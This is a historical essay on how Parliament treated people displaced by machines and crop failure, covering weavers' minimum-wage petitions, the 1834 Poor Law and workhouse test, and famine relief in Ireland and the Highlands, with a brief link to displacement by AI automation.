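The weavers' main request for thirty years was a legal minimum wage. George Rose introduced a bill for one in May 1808, but told the Commons he did so to satisfy the petitioners, not because he believed in it. According to Hansard, speaker after speaker expressed sympathy but opposed the bill, and Rose withdrew it the same day. *The Industrial Revolution* contrasts this debate with one in 1795, when members discussed a minimum-wage bill much more favourably. In 1809 the weavers of Lancaster petitioned for a minimum wage. According to Hansard, one member wanted to dismiss the petition at once, arguing that it was kinder to end their hopes quickly, but the House let it lie on the table.

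Members gave four main reasons for refusing:

- Employers would hire fewer people at a higher wage and keep only the best workers.
- A guaranteed wage would draw still more people into an overcrowded trade.
- Parliament could not fix pay in one trade without having to fix it in all of them.
- Workers and employers should be free to agree on any wage they liked. A committee of 1811 said that interference would violate the "perfect liberty of every individual to dispose of his time and labour".

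By the 1830s the weavers had gained some respectable allies. Hansard records three petitions from Bolton in March 1834, one signed by 10,000 people, one by magistrates and clergy, and one by 45 manufacturers. Some employers wanted a minimum rate because rivals who cut wages could undersell them. A select committee then voted 15 to 10 to recommend local boards to set weaving rates. When Maxwell asked leave to bring in a bill to create the boards in 1835, the Commons refused by 129 votes to 41.

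Bowring made the best case against the bill. He argued that if the legal rate were 10 shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at 9, the weaver would take the 9 and the law would fail. If employers did obey the law, handwoven cloth would cost more and they would switch to power looms sooner. Many weavers in Bowring's Kilmarnock constituency had petitioned for the boards, so he said he would not vote. But the division list shows him paired with an absent supporter of the bill, so the weavers still lost a vote.

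Parliament's failure to offer the weavers anything else is better evidence of indifference than its refusal of the bill, since Bowring was probably right that a minimum wage would have cost jobs. William Gillon, who supported the bill, challenged the government to propose a grant of £20 million for the weavers, the sum Parliament had recently voted to compensate slave owners in the West Indies. Divided among 800,000 people, it would have come to £25 each, or about 91 weeks' pay at 5s 6d a week. Another member observed that Parliament already kept up the price of corn for the benefit of landowners. Several of the bill's opponents were consistent, since they also wanted to repeal the Corn Laws, but Parliament as a whole interfered in markets on behalf of people with property while telling the weavers that such interference was impossible.

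Two years later, Maxwell proposed a bill that would only have made weaving prices public. He moved it as an amendment to a motion to adjourn, and Hansard records that the House voted 82 to 39 to adjourn. The government objected mainly to the timing that night, but its trade minister said he would also oppose the bill at later stages.

The last big inquiry, the Royal Commission on Hand-Loom Weavers, reported in 1841. Its investigators toured the weaving districts and recorded the poverty in detail. One commissioner wrote that the weaver's best friends would "assist him to transfer his labour to other channels of industry." But according to *The Industrial Revolution*, the commission thought charity, not the state, should pay for this assistance. A weaver in his fifties could not change industries without money to move, or to live on while he learned another trade.

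### Relief when a whole district is poor

Opponents of a minimum wage assumed that the parish would help those who could not earn enough. But in the slump of 1826–27, so many people needed relief that local funds were nearly exhausted in many places, and the poorer ratepayers were themselves asking for help. The emigration committee found distress "bordering upon actual famine" in much of Lancashire and in parts of Yorkshire, Cheshire, Cumberland and Scotland. It credited large charitable collections with preventing both famine and riots.

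A local tax is badly suited to this kind of displacement. When one trade supports a whole district, its collapse both increases the number of claimants and reduces the income that the parish can tax. The parish then has to take a larger share of local income to keep payments level. The factory districts and merchants that gained from cheap cloth paid rates only in their own parishes. England as a whole could have afforded much more, but it had no national fund for poor relief.

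The committee concluded that the weavers' work was unlikely to return and proposed sending them to North America. A charity, the Manufacturers' Relief Committee, offered £25,000 if others raised another £50,000. At roughly £62 a family, the full £75,000 would have moved about 1,200 families, or between six and seven thousand people. That is less than 1 percent of the 800,000 people whom the weavers' supporters later counted.

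In the West of England, weavers survived on local road work, allotments, charity and parish relief, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. In Belfast in 1826, several hundred fathers broke stones for the roads at 10 pence a day, or 5 shillings for a six-day week.

Weavers fared worst in India, where they had no claim on any English parish. Bowring told the Commons that American imports of Indian cotton cloth had fallen from nearly 800,000 pieces in 1800 to fewer than 4,000 in 1830, and that many weavers around Dacca had died of hunger. Most of the survivors went into farming. Bowring blamed only the power loom and left out British trade policy. Nobody in the debate suggested that Britain owed these weavers anything.

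### Why the problem faded, and for whom

British weavers had too little leverage to get more. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to better-off householders in the towns, and few people earning 6 shillings a week qualified. Strikes were also of little use, because weavers worked in scattered homes, newcomers could quickly learn to replace them, and a long stoppage would have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Petitioners quoted in Hansard in May 1834 complained that any one employer could cut wages and force the others to follow.

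Handloom weaving eventually shrank because young people stopped entering it. William Hickson, one of the commissioners, reported in 1840 that the young were leaving while the old were stranded, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Bootmaking followed a similar course later in the century. Schneider and Vipond cite research that found machines eliminated about 150,000 jobs while 142,000 new ones were created, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs.

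The recovery was less complete for women. Schneider thinks the end of hand spinning was probably an important reason why women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. The spinners' daughters and granddaughters may have lived better than the spinners had, but many depended on a husband's wage.

For the weavers, at least, the problem was temporary, which made it easy for Parliament to wait. Each year some of the old weavers died and few young ones replaced them. A pension for those who remained would have cost less every year and eventually ended, but Parliament did not provide one.

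Under full automation, the children of displaced workers could not move into other jobs as the weavers' children did. Schneider and Vipond describe the fear that AI would do the new jobs as well as the old ones. In that case the number of people in need would grow as each generation came of age, and a government that waited for the problem to pass would face more claimants every year.

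## The 1834 Poor Law reform and the retreat from relief

In March 1834, a royal commission recommended that parishes stop giving relief to able-bodied people in their own homes. Weavers from Bolton petitioned the House of Commons the same month. Members who opposed a minimum wage for weavers had assumed that the parish would help anyone who could not earn enough. Parliament adopted much of the commission's plan later that year. By 1841, England and Wales were spending 43 percent less per head on relief, after inflation, than in 1831, although national income had grown.

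### The case against relief

Spending on poor relief was high in the early 1830s but below its peak. According to Boyer, parishes spent £7.9 million in the year to March 1818 and £6.8 million in 1831, and real spending per head was about 8 percent lower in 1831. But wheat prices had been falling since 1813, so farmers were paying the poor rate out of smaller incomes.

Critics of relief already had a theory of why it should be cut. Joseph Townsend argued in 1786 that the poor were like goats and dogs on a Pacific island, whose numbers settled at whatever level the food supply could support. He thought that relief upset this balance and that "only hunger" could drive the poor to work. Thomas Malthus made a similar case in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), which became far more influential.

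Malthus started from two human drives, hunger and sex, and concluded that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. Poverty normally slowed this growth because couples put off marriage until they could support children. If the parish paid an allowance for each child, they had less reason to wait, so they would marry younger and have larger families at other people's expense. Malthus also thought workers needed the fear of hunger to make them please their employers and save, and relief removed that fear. He therefore expected relief to increase poverty.

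This argument implies that any help for able-bodied people does harm, whatever the detailed rules of the scheme, but Block and Somers object that the rules mattered a great deal. By the 1820s much relief went to labourers who were out of work in winter. Parish officers in a small village knew which farms were hiring, so they could refuse anyone who had turned down a job. Malthus had a stronger case against child allowances, which may have raised births in the late 1820s. But children born then were too young to compete for work in 1830, so they can't explain why grown men had none.

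### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm workers in Kent began rioting in August 1830, and the unrest spread across 45 counties. People called these the Swing riots after "Captain Swing", the imaginary leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. The unrest included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

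Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which parishes had machines, and compares this with reports of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a known machine and in 13.6 percent of the others. Winter unemployment was also higher where machines had spread, at 7.6 percent against 5.5 percent, while summer unemployment was no different.

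This comparison could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers were less likely to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but soil had no clear connection with unrest in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, though the records contain so few earlier incidents that a weak connection between soil and earlier unrest would have been hard to detect.

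The size of the effect is less certain. Caprettini and Voth estimate that each machine installed because of the soil led to more than six extra riots, although the average parish had only 0.3. They found advertisements for machines in just 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. Each machine in their data probably stands for several that they could not find, so the estimate per machine is likely too high.

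The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. The government sent troops against the rioters, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which were later commuted.

### The riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The riots helped change who could vote. In March 1831 Lord Grey's government won the first vote on its bill to reform Parliament by 302 to 301, then called a general election to get a larger majority. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, found that supporters of reform did better in constituencies more exposed to the Swing riots, and estimate that reformers would not have won a majority without the riots. Peaceful meetings and petitions directly affected how members voted in March, but the riots did not.

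The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year in the towns, and to tenants paying £50 a year in the counties. About a fifth of adult men could vote afterwards. The new voters included many shopkeepers and larger tenant farmers, who paid the poor rate. The farm labourers whose riots had helped bring about the reform still could not vote.

### The royal commission and its remedy

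Boyer gives three reasons why the government appointed a royal commission on the Poor Laws in 1832: the growth in spending since the previous century, the criticism from Malthus and other economists, and the Swing riots. The economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick wrote its report. They blamed relief for idleness, low wages, early marriage and disorder, so the riots became a reason to restrict relief rather than extend it.

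The 1834 reform's main principle was less eligibility, which meant that a person on relief must be worse off than the poorest labourer who supported himself. To enforce this, the parish would apply the workhouse test, offering able-bodied people and their families a place in a workhouse and no other relief. In theory, only people with no alternative would accept, so officials would not have to judge who was telling the truth about their need.

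An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose a labourer can earn 9 shillings a week by hard work. If the parish offers him 8 shillings to live at home without working, he may prefer that. If the parish instead offers food and lodging worth 8 shillings in a workhouse, and he would give up 4 shillings to avoid living there, the offer is worth only 4 shillings to him, so he keeps his job. A man with no job and no savings would still enter the workhouse.

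The test saved money only if most people refused the offer, because keeping someone in a workhouse usually cost more than helping them at home. It also created no work, so in January, when farms were not hiring, the second man would have lost his freedom without any employer gaining a worker. And where the poorest labourers could barely feed themselves, a parish could not give paupers much less without starving them. Workhouses therefore relied on confinement, strict routine and the separation of families to make relief unattractive.

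Less eligibility is a dangerous principle for displaced people because it ties relief to the lowest wage. If machines push that wage below what a person needs to live on, the principle requires relief to fall below that level too, however rich the country has become.

The commission also proposed taking control away from individual parishes by grouping them into larger districts, called Poor Law unions, and creating a central body to direct them. The 1834 Act did both, but left the rules on outdoor relief to three new Poor Law Commissioners.

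### What was wrong with the commission's evidence

The commission's reports and the statements it gathered filled 26 volumes and more than 13,000 pages, which helped give the inquiry a reputation for over a century as a pioneering work of social science. But only about a tenth of English and Welsh parishes answered its questions about the poor, and nobody knows how typical those parishes were.

Block and Somers criticise how the commission chose and used this evidence. The report relied on hundreds of stories from local officials, mostly clergymen, and contained little data analysis. Investigators almost never questioned people who received relief. The report also treated very different schemes as a single "allowance system", so complaints about one could discredit them all. For example, one employer in Cambridgeshire reported that men would do little work and tell him, "if you discharge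 us, you must keep us". These men were on a make-work scheme that shared out the unemployed among local employers, so their behaviour was poor evidence about labourers who received a child allowance while working in ordinary jobs.

The commission had largely settled on its explanation before it began. The economic historian R. H. Tawney called its report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical". The historians Sidney and Beatrice Webb agreed with the commission's criticism of wage allowances but complained that it had not investigated what made people destitute. Its own returns contained some of the answer, and Schneider later used them to trace the loss of women's work in spinning.

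### How much spending fell

Boyer's figures show a sharp fall after 1831 and no lasting recovery over the next fifty years.

| Year | Spending (£ million) | Real spending per head (1803 = 100) | Share of GDP | Share of recipients in workhouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | 6.8 | 108 | 2.00% | no figure |
| 1841 | 4.8 | 62 | 1.12% | 14.8% |
| 1861 | 5.8 | 60 | 0.86% | 13.2% |
| 1871 | 7.9 | 73 | no figure | 14.2% |
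| 1881 | 8.1 | 69 | 0.70% | 22.3% |

Real spending on poor relief per head was slightly lower in 1841 than in 1776. The country could have afforded its old level of relief. If parishes had gone on spending 2 percent of GDP, they would have spent about £8.5 million in 1841 instead of £4.8 million.

Most of the fall came by 1836, when parishes had cut their cash spending by 31 percent. The rest came over the next five years, as prices and population rose while cash spending hardly changed. Relief can therefore fall without anyone voting for another cut if the budget stays the same in pounds.

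The average recipient also got less. In 1841 officials counted 8.3 percent of the population on relief on an average day, and perhaps 18.5 percent received it at some point in the year. Dividing relief's share of GDP by these figures puts the average recipient's relief at between 6 and 14 percent of average income, compared with about 19 percent in 1802–03. The commission had aimed its criticism at able-bodied workers, but *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (Chapman 2020) notes that the new authorities cut support for every group of paupers. In the 225 rural unions in the study, real spending per head fell by 30 percent between the reform and 1861.

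Rural landowners gained most of the control over these authorities. Ratepayers elected a board of guardians to run each union, but people with more valuable property had more votes. Someone who owned and occupied expensive property could cast twelve votes. Voting was not secret, only people with substantial property could stand for election, and local magistrates, usually landowners, sat on the boards without being elected.

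This helps explain why spending fell so quickly. The Act weakened the farmers who, according to Boyer, had used relief to keep their workers through the winter. Landowners had less reason than farmers to fund such relief, because a tenant who paid a high poor rate could afford less rent. Chapman, unlike Boyer, describes many of the old parishes as fairly democratic, but in both accounts power moved towards people who had more to gain from lower spending.

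### Northern resistance and continued outdoor relief

Most rural parishes had joined unions by 1839, and most unions had built or were building a workhouse. The commissioners had much more trouble in the industrial north, where they began to set up unions in 1837. Working people organised against the new law, with support from some Tories who disliked its harshness and Malthus's theory. Their opposition delayed the reform in several industrial cities.

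Workhouses were especially unsuited to factory towns, where a slump could put thousands of people out of work at once and a recovery could make their labour valuable again within a year or two. So in 1842 the authorities permitted outdoor relief for able-bodied men in places without a usable workhouse, if the men did a task of work in return. A stricter order in 1844 banned most outdoor relief for able-bodied people in the unions it covered, but another in 1852 extended the use of work tasks. Parishes continued to support unemployed people in industrial cities during the slumps of 1841–42 and 1847–48, and in the 1860s when the American Civil War cut off Lancashire's cotton.

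Historians disagree about how far the ban on outdoor relief succeeded. Some point to the falling number of able-bodied men in the national relief figures, and others to evidence that local officials evaded the rules. About 85 percent of recipients still lived outside workhouses in 1841, but many of them were children or people too old or ill to work, whom the ban did not target. Better evidence comes from Lynn Hollen Lees's study of three London parishes and six provincial towns around 1850, where most working-age men who got relief received it outside the workhouse. Northern protesters and local officials seem to have been more successful at keeping outdoor relief available than at maintaining its value.

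### Whether the reform brought economic gains

The political economists had promised that less relief would mean more work, fewer early marriages and a more productive countryside. Clark and Page's *Welfare reform, 1834* tested this promise by comparing parishes, which had differed widely in how much relief they gave before the reform. Generous parishes had more to cut, so if relief had done serious damage, they should have improved most afterwards. Farm rents are a useful measure of improvement because land cannot move. If labourers worked harder or farms became more productive, tenants could pay more for the land.

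Clark and Page found no evidence of the social costs that critics had blamed on the old system. Lower taxes could have raised rents by themselves, so rents would have had to rise by more than the tax saving to show a wider economic gain. The test is weaker for manufacturing towns, where farm rents are poor evidence about the labour market, but the commission had based its case mainly on the farming districts. If the cuts brought no improvement there, they mostly moved income from the poor to ratepayers and landowners.

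### The further cuts of the 1870s

Another retreat began in the 1870s, this time without a new law. The Local Government Board, the department then in charge of poor relief, encouraged unions to stop helping people at home. The Charity Organization Society, founded in 1869, campaigned for the same policy. Both argued that easily available relief destroyed self-reliance. The Society added that unions would save money because most applicants would refuse to enter a workhouse.

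The number of people on outdoor relief fell by 33 percent between 1871 and 1876. Real spending per head fell by only 14 percent over the same years, partly because keeping a person in a workhouse was expensive. The campaign affected all kinds of paupers, including old people whom the 1834 commission had been willing to leave at home. Its effects varied greatly between cities. In 1893 more than 70 percent of paupers in Manchester and Liverpool were in workhouses, while most of those in Leeds and Newcastle still received relief at home.

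Many poor people then stopped applying. Boyer describes how, over these decades, people came to regard relief as shameful rather than as an entitlement. In York, 3,451 people received poor relief in 1900, although a survey of the city estimated that 7,230 were living in severe poverty. A government that looked only at the falling number of claimants could have wrongly concluded that need was falling.

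### Riots, ratepayers and the vote

Parliament cut relief in 1834, after the Swing riots. If fear of disorder made property owners provide for the poor, relief should have risen, most of all in the counties where the riots were worst. But the south had rioted after decades of heavy spending on relief, so ministers could reasonably doubt that relief kept the peace, and the army had shown it could restore order. The political concession that followed the riots, the 1832 Reform Act, gave the vote to middle-class men.

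The northern protests had better results, perhaps because they interfered directly with setting up the new system. Disorder can therefore delay cuts to relief, but the Swing riots are strong evidence that it cannot be relied on to produce support, because rioters do not choose how the government responds.

The Reform Act may also help explain the cut. In *Suffering from Suffrage*, a study of England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia, Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen (2021) argue that where poor relief was already publicly funded, giving more people the vote mainly reduced that relief. The English timing fits, since Parliament cut relief two years after it extended the vote to more ratepayers. But the riots, low wheat prices and the influence of the economists all came at around the same time, so the timing cannot show how much the new voters mattered.

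Evidence from English towns later in the century shows the mechanism more closely, although it concerns sanitation rather than poor relief. *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2008) compares spending on water, sewers and streets in about 75 towns between 1868 and 1886. Extending the franchise reduced spending where less than 40 percent of adult men could vote, and increased it above that level.

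They explain the fall with a model in which every taxpayer pays the same amount and gains from public works in proportion to the capital they own. A middle-class voter gains less than a rich one but has more people to share the bill with. Let *r* be the capital of a rich taxpayer divided by that of a middle-class one, and let *m* be the number of times by which the tax base grows when the middle class joins it. Spending falls if

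*r* > *m*.

In a town with 100 rich taxpayers, adding 300 middle-class ones makes *m* equal to 4. Spending falls if each rich taxpayer owns more than four times as much capital as each middle-class one.

*Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, by Chapman, found the opposite pattern in annual records from 150 towns. Spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, peaked when about half of adult men could vote, and then fell as poorer men gained the vote. Chapman reran the earlier comparison and concluded that the larger dataset explained the difference. This casts doubt on the claim that middle-class voters held down spending on sanitation. It also suggests that very poor voters may prefer lower taxes to a new sewer because they need the money for food.

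Neither result transfers easily to poor relief, because town councils had no legal power to provide it and poor people had more to gain from it than from most other spending. Chapman (2026), the published version of Chapman's work on the Poor Law, provides a more relevant test. In 1894 Parliament abolished extra votes for property owners, unelected seats and the property qualification for guardians, and introduced a secret ballot. Spending on relief then rose, by more where local incomes were more unequal and by less where landed elites had been powerful. Few of the poorest people had the time to serve as guardians, so farmers ran most rural boards even after the reform.

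Middle-class ratepayers probably made the 1834 cut easier to pass, but the electoral rules for the new boards of guardians better explain why it lasted. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867, yet relief fell again a few years later, because the guardians who set spending were still elected under rules that gave more votes to people with more property.

These rules also excluded anyone who had received relief in the previous year. A labourer who lost his work to a threshing machine and applied to the parish would lose any say in how much it gave him. If the same rule applied in a society where machines displaced most workers, the electorate would shrink as more people needed relief, and the remaining taxpayers would decide what everyone else received.

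## Famine relief in Ireland and the Scottish Highlands, 1845–1856

In 1838 Parliament gave Ireland a poor law modelled on the English reform of 1834, with a workhouse in each of 130 districts, funded by a tax on local property. Potato blight, a plant disease, reached Ireland in 1845 and began to destroy the main food of about three million people. It reached the Scottish Highlands in 1846. The same government handled relief in both places, and the same Treasury official, Charles Trevelyan, directed much of it. About a million people died in Ireland, an eighth of the population, while few Highlanders starved.

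### Potatoes, sheep and unwanted tenants

Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801, but its income per head was about half of Great Britain's, according to *Ireland's Great Famine* (Ó Gráda). The poorest third of the population ate almost nothing but potatoes, up to 5 kilos a day for a grown man. An acre of potatoes could feed about three times as many people as an acre of grain, so a family could live on a very small plot. Farmers often paid their labourers with the use of such a plot instead of money. When the crop failed, these families had no wages to buy other food, and no other food was as cheap.

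Highlanders had come to depend on potatoes for different reasons. Over the previous fifty years, landlords had removed thousands of families from inland areas to make room for sheep. Hunter's *The other famine* describes how landlords resettled many of these families on coastal crofts of three or four acres of poor land. They deliberately made the crofts too small to live on so that tenants would work at fishing or at burning seaweed for soda ash. By the 1840s the seaweed trade had collapsed.

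In both Ireland and the Highlands, many landlords would have earned more from a few large farms than from many small ones. The potato blight therefore hit people whose labour was already worth little to local landowners.

### Public works and soup kitchens in Ireland

Blight destroyed about a third of the Irish potato crop in 1845. Sir Robert Peel's Conservative government imported maize and funded public works, mostly roads, half by grant and half by loan. The works employed 97,000 people at their peak. *The Irish Crisis*, Trevelyan's 1848 defence of government policy, puts the cost of relief up to mid-August 1846 at £733,372, about half of it in loans. Ó Gráda finds no significant rise in deaths that season.

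In 1846 the blight took nearly the whole potato crop. Lord John Russell's Whig government, which had just taken office, kept the public works but required Irish districts to repay their full cost. It also stopped ordering food from abroad, kept food depots only in the west, and would not open them while private dealers were selling at reasonable prices. Trevelyan argued that merchants would not import grain if they expected the government to undercut them. This was a real risk, but much of rural Ireland had no grain merchants because people had always grown their own food, and some had to walk twenty miles to buy a stone of meal.

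Employment on the public works rose from 114,000 in October 1846 to 734,000 in March 1847. According to Ó Gráda, the works did not stop the famine because they did not target the neediest, paid too little, and exposed hungry, badly clothed people to the winter. Trevelyan himself recorded that people were starving while employed on the works because their pay could not support a family at that winter's food prices.

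Parliament then replaced the public works with free soup. According to Gray's *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, the kitchens fed more than three million people a day in the summer of 1847, and deaths seem to have fallen while they were open. They are the best evidence that the state could reach most of the people at risk. But food prices dropped that summer, and ministers decided that Ireland could now manage the famine locally. They closed the kitchens and left relief to the workhouses and the Irish ratepayers who funded them.

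Blight largely spared the 1847 crop but ruined most of the 1848 crop. The workhouses could not cope with so many people, and about a quarter of all famine deaths occurred in them, many from infectious disease. A quarter of the population died in some western counties, while a few counties on the east coast lost hardly anyone.

### How the relief law rewarded eviction

Irish landlords and tenants usually shared the poor rate, but landlords paid all of it on holdings worth less than £4 a year. This became very expensive after June 1847, when a new Poor Law act made Irish property owners responsible for most relief.

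Suppose a landlord has ten tenants on plots valued at £3 each, and the rate is 5 shillings in the pound. He owes £7 10s a year even if none of them can pay rent. If he evicts them and lets the land as one farm valued at £30, he owes half the rate, or £3 15s, and has a tenant who can pay rent. The ten families may then need relief, but he shares that cost with the other ratepayers.

The same act gave landlords a way to remove tenants. Its quarter-acre clause (the Gregory clause) denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre. A family with two acres had to give up nearly all its land to get food, and landlords used the clause to make tenants surrender their whole holding. These families had no land to farm when the potato crop recovered, so a temporary crop failure displaced them permanently.

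Legal evictions permanently removed about half a million people from their homes, according to an estimate that *Famine Clearances* by Ó Murchadha calls relatively moderate. The estimate excludes informal evictions and supposedly voluntary surrenders. Mass evictions began suddenly in late 1847 and peaked in 1850. In County Clare, landlords evicted one person in ten between 1849 and 1854. The blight was already two years old when the mass evictions began, which suggests that the new law mattered. But landlords had also lost two years of rent by then, and some had wanted larger farms well before 1845.

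Many landlords evicted more tenants than was good for their own income. Ó Murchadha describes estates with too few people left to farm them, where land went to waste and rents fell for several years. Evicted families often stayed nearby in huts of branches and turf because they feared the workhouse, and enormous numbers died there. About one and a quarter million people emigrated, according to University College Cork's *The Great Irish Famine*. Most paid their own way, which the poorest labourers could not afford.

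### Landlords, churches and the Central Board in the Highlands

The blight put at most about 200,000 Highlanders at serious risk. They had a weaker legal claim to help than the Irish, because the Scottish Poor Law of 1845 gave nothing to people who were able to work. Far fewer Highlanders than Irish died, so a legal right to relief cannot explain the difference in deaths.

The government expected Highland landlords to feed or employ their tenants. It offered them loans for drainage works and sold meal at two depots, but only at market prices. Its officers inspected estates and threatened to recover the cost of relief from owners who did nothing, if necessary by selling their land. Landlords' responses varied greatly. James Matheson, who had made a fortune in the China trade, spent £33,000 over three years on his tenants on the island of Lewis. Colonel John Gordon was one of the richest men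 in Scotland, but in January 1847 a government inspector found his tenants on Barra living on cockles.

The Free Church, a Presbyterian body that had recently split from the Church of Scotland, acted sooner than the state. Hunter reports that by the end of 1846 it was delivering oatmeal across the West Highlands, including to Catholics on Barra. It also took more than 3,000 men to jobs on the Lowland railways. The people it helped had almost no leverage, so this is a clear case of aid given from a sense of obligation.

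In February 1847 the church's relief committee merged with two city committees to form the Central Board, which ran Highland relief until 1850. According to Arnaud's *Famine, Relief and Resistance* (2022), its fund of £209,376 made it the wealthiest charity in nineteenth-century Scotland. Arnaud cites the historian T. M. Devine, who describes the Board as almost an arm of government, through which Trevelyan controlled relief while the state appeared not to intervene.

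The Board's terms were harsh. It gave a man a pound and a half of meal for a day's labour, usually on roads and drains. From 1848 it cut this to one pound if he showed too little enthusiasm. Many people refused to take part, and in the Skye parish of Kilmuir only ten men joined the roadworks in April 1848.

The money had nearly run out by September 1850, when the Board closed. Potatoes were still failing, but the government refused to replace the fund. Landlords feared that they would have to support their tenants indefinitely, and many pressed them to emigrate. Devine estimates that 16,553 people left between 1846 and 1857, though this probably includes only those whose landlords paid their passage. Some went willingly, but tenants on Lewis faced eviction for unpaid rent if they stayed. Gordon shipped about 1,700 people from Barra and South Uist to Quebec, where they arrived destitute. By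 the late 1850s the crofting districts had about a third fewer people than before the blight.

### Why far fewer Highlanders died

Gray, drawing on Devine, gives three reasons why the death toll was lower in the Highlands than in Ireland: the Highland crisis was smaller, industrial Scotland sent proportionately more charity for longer, and Highland landlords were more able and willing to help. He finds little difference in government policy between the two.

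| | Ireland | Highlands |
|---|---|---|
| People at greatest risk | about 3 million | up to 200,000 |
| Main relief fund | £8–10 million from the Treasury, much of it lent | £209,376 from the Central Board |
| Fund per person at risk | £2 13s to £3 7s | about £1 1s |
| Deaths | about 1 million | no reliable count, but few from starvation |

By this rough measure the Irish fund was larger per person at risk, so the size of the Board's fund cannot explain why so many more Highlanders survived. The figures exclude charity in Ireland and what landlords spent. Highlanders also needed less help after the first winter, because later crop failures were less severe and death rates had returned to normal by the end of 1847. Ireland lost most of another crop in 1848, after the soup kitchens had closed.

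Relief also placed a smaller burden on Scotland's better-off districts, because fewer than one Scot in ten was at risk, while more than a third of Ireland's people depended on the potato. The ability to pay for relief varied within Ireland too. In an essay discussed in The Irish Times' *John Mitchel, Ulster and the Great Irish Famine*, Ó Gráda attributes Ulster's lower death toll partly to its more varied economy and less indebted landlords, who could better afford relief and were less likely to evict.

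Local wealth mattered this much only because ministers had decided that local people should pay for relief. As in the weaving districts, the local rate raised the least money in the places that needed the most relief. Ireland and the Highlands were both part of the United Kingdom, one of the richest states in the world, and Parliament could have spread the cost across all the country's taxpayers.

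### Doctrine and prejudice

Trevelyan and his superior Charles Wood, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted to change Irish society as well as save money. Trevelyan believed God had sent the blight to end Ireland's dependence on the potato. He mainly blamed the landlords and expected the cost of relief to make them improve their estates or sell to someone who would. When people in County Clare asked for wages to work their own farms, he ridiculed the idea that "the Government should be made to support the people".

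Historians disagree about how far ministers thought Ireland had too many people. Ó Gráda emphasises a religious version of Malthus's theory, in which the blight was a divine remedy for overpopulation. History Ireland's *The triumph of dogma* describes an almost opposite economic view, that Ireland could support several times its population if its land had better owners. Either belief could justify refusing relief, and the second did so without hostility to the poor.

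Prejudice made it easier to refuse relief. In August 1847 Lord Clarendon, who headed the Irish administration, wrote that the Irish "deserve to be left to their fate". By late 1848 he was asking for more relief and accusing Wood and Trevelyan of watching coolly while people died. The British public gave generously early in 1847, but its sympathy faded as the famine went on.

Doctrine and prejudice cannot fully explain why Ireland did worse than the Highlands. The Treasury applied similar principles in the Highlands, and the Central Board's reports complained of the Gaels' "natural, inherent and unconquerable idleness". Scottish donors gave to the Board despite these attitudes, and their money did not depend on the Treasury's approval.

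### Votes and riots

Ireland elected members to the Parliament in London, but property qualifications kept the people who lived on potatoes from voting. British taxpayers had more influence. Russell led a minority government, and after the election of August 1847 he complained that it had lost seats because British voters thought it had done too much for Ireland.

Gray doubts that self-government would have been enough, though an Irish parliament might have acted differently. Finland governed itself and still suffered a devastating famine in 1867–68. An Irish parliament elected under the same property rules would also have represented many of the landlords carrying out the evictions.

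Riots had better results in Scotland than in Ireland. Early in 1847, crowds in the fishing towns of north-east Scotland seized carts and blocked harbours to stop grain from leaving. Soldiers opened fire in one town, but Hunter thinks cheap food, paid for by local merchants and professionals, did most to restore order. The rioters were mostly townspeople in a region with productive farms and prosperous neighbours.

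In Ireland, officials stopped public works where labourers attacked the staff. Food riots then became less common as people weakened, and by the time the mass evictions began, many of the organisers were in jail or dead. People in a famine therefore cannot rely on the threat of disorder to get relief, because they lose the strength to riot as their need grows.

### Whether the financial crisis forced the cuts

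*Laissez-faire, the Irish famine, and British financial crisis* (Read, 2015) offers a different explanation for the cuts of 1847. It argues that the government could not borrow to pay for relief without causing panic in the financial markets. People could exchange Bank of England notes for gold, and the Bank Charter Act of 1844 tied the number of notes the Bank could issue to its gold reserves. After the bad harvests of 1846, Britain had to import more food than usual, and gold flowed out of the country to pay for it. The Bank raised its lending rate in the spring of 1847, credit became scarce, and many businesses failed that autumn. A large loan for Ireland could have made the crisis worse.

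Read's account fits the timing of the June 1847 act and the closure of the soup kitchens, but not the decision to make Irish districts repay the full cost of public works, which the government took in August 1846, months before gold began to drain away. The crisis also cannot easily explain why ministers refused Clarendon's requests at the end of 1848. At the time, Russell blamed the British public's hostility to further spending more than the Treasury.

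Parliament was also partly responsible for the limit on borrowing. By October 1847 the cabinet was considering suspending the Bank Charter Act, according to the Liberal Democrat History Group. Ministers could also have tried to raise taxes, though their minority government might have lost the vote. The financial crisis probably explains why relief fell abruptly in 1847, but public opinion and the Treasury's beliefs better explain why it stayed low.

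### What Britain could have afforded

Estimates of what the government spent on the Irish famine range from about £8 million (Bates 2013) to £10 million (Professor Liam Kennedy, in Newstalk's *Compensation for the Famine doesn't make sense*). Irish ratepayers were supposed to repay much of this money. English and Welsh parishes spent £4.8 million on poor relief in 1841, so the Treasury's spending on the whole famine was about equal to two years of ordinary relief in England and Wales. Boyer's figures for 1841 imply a national income of roughly £430 million. Spread over five years, the Treasury's spending would have been less than half a percent of that income each year.

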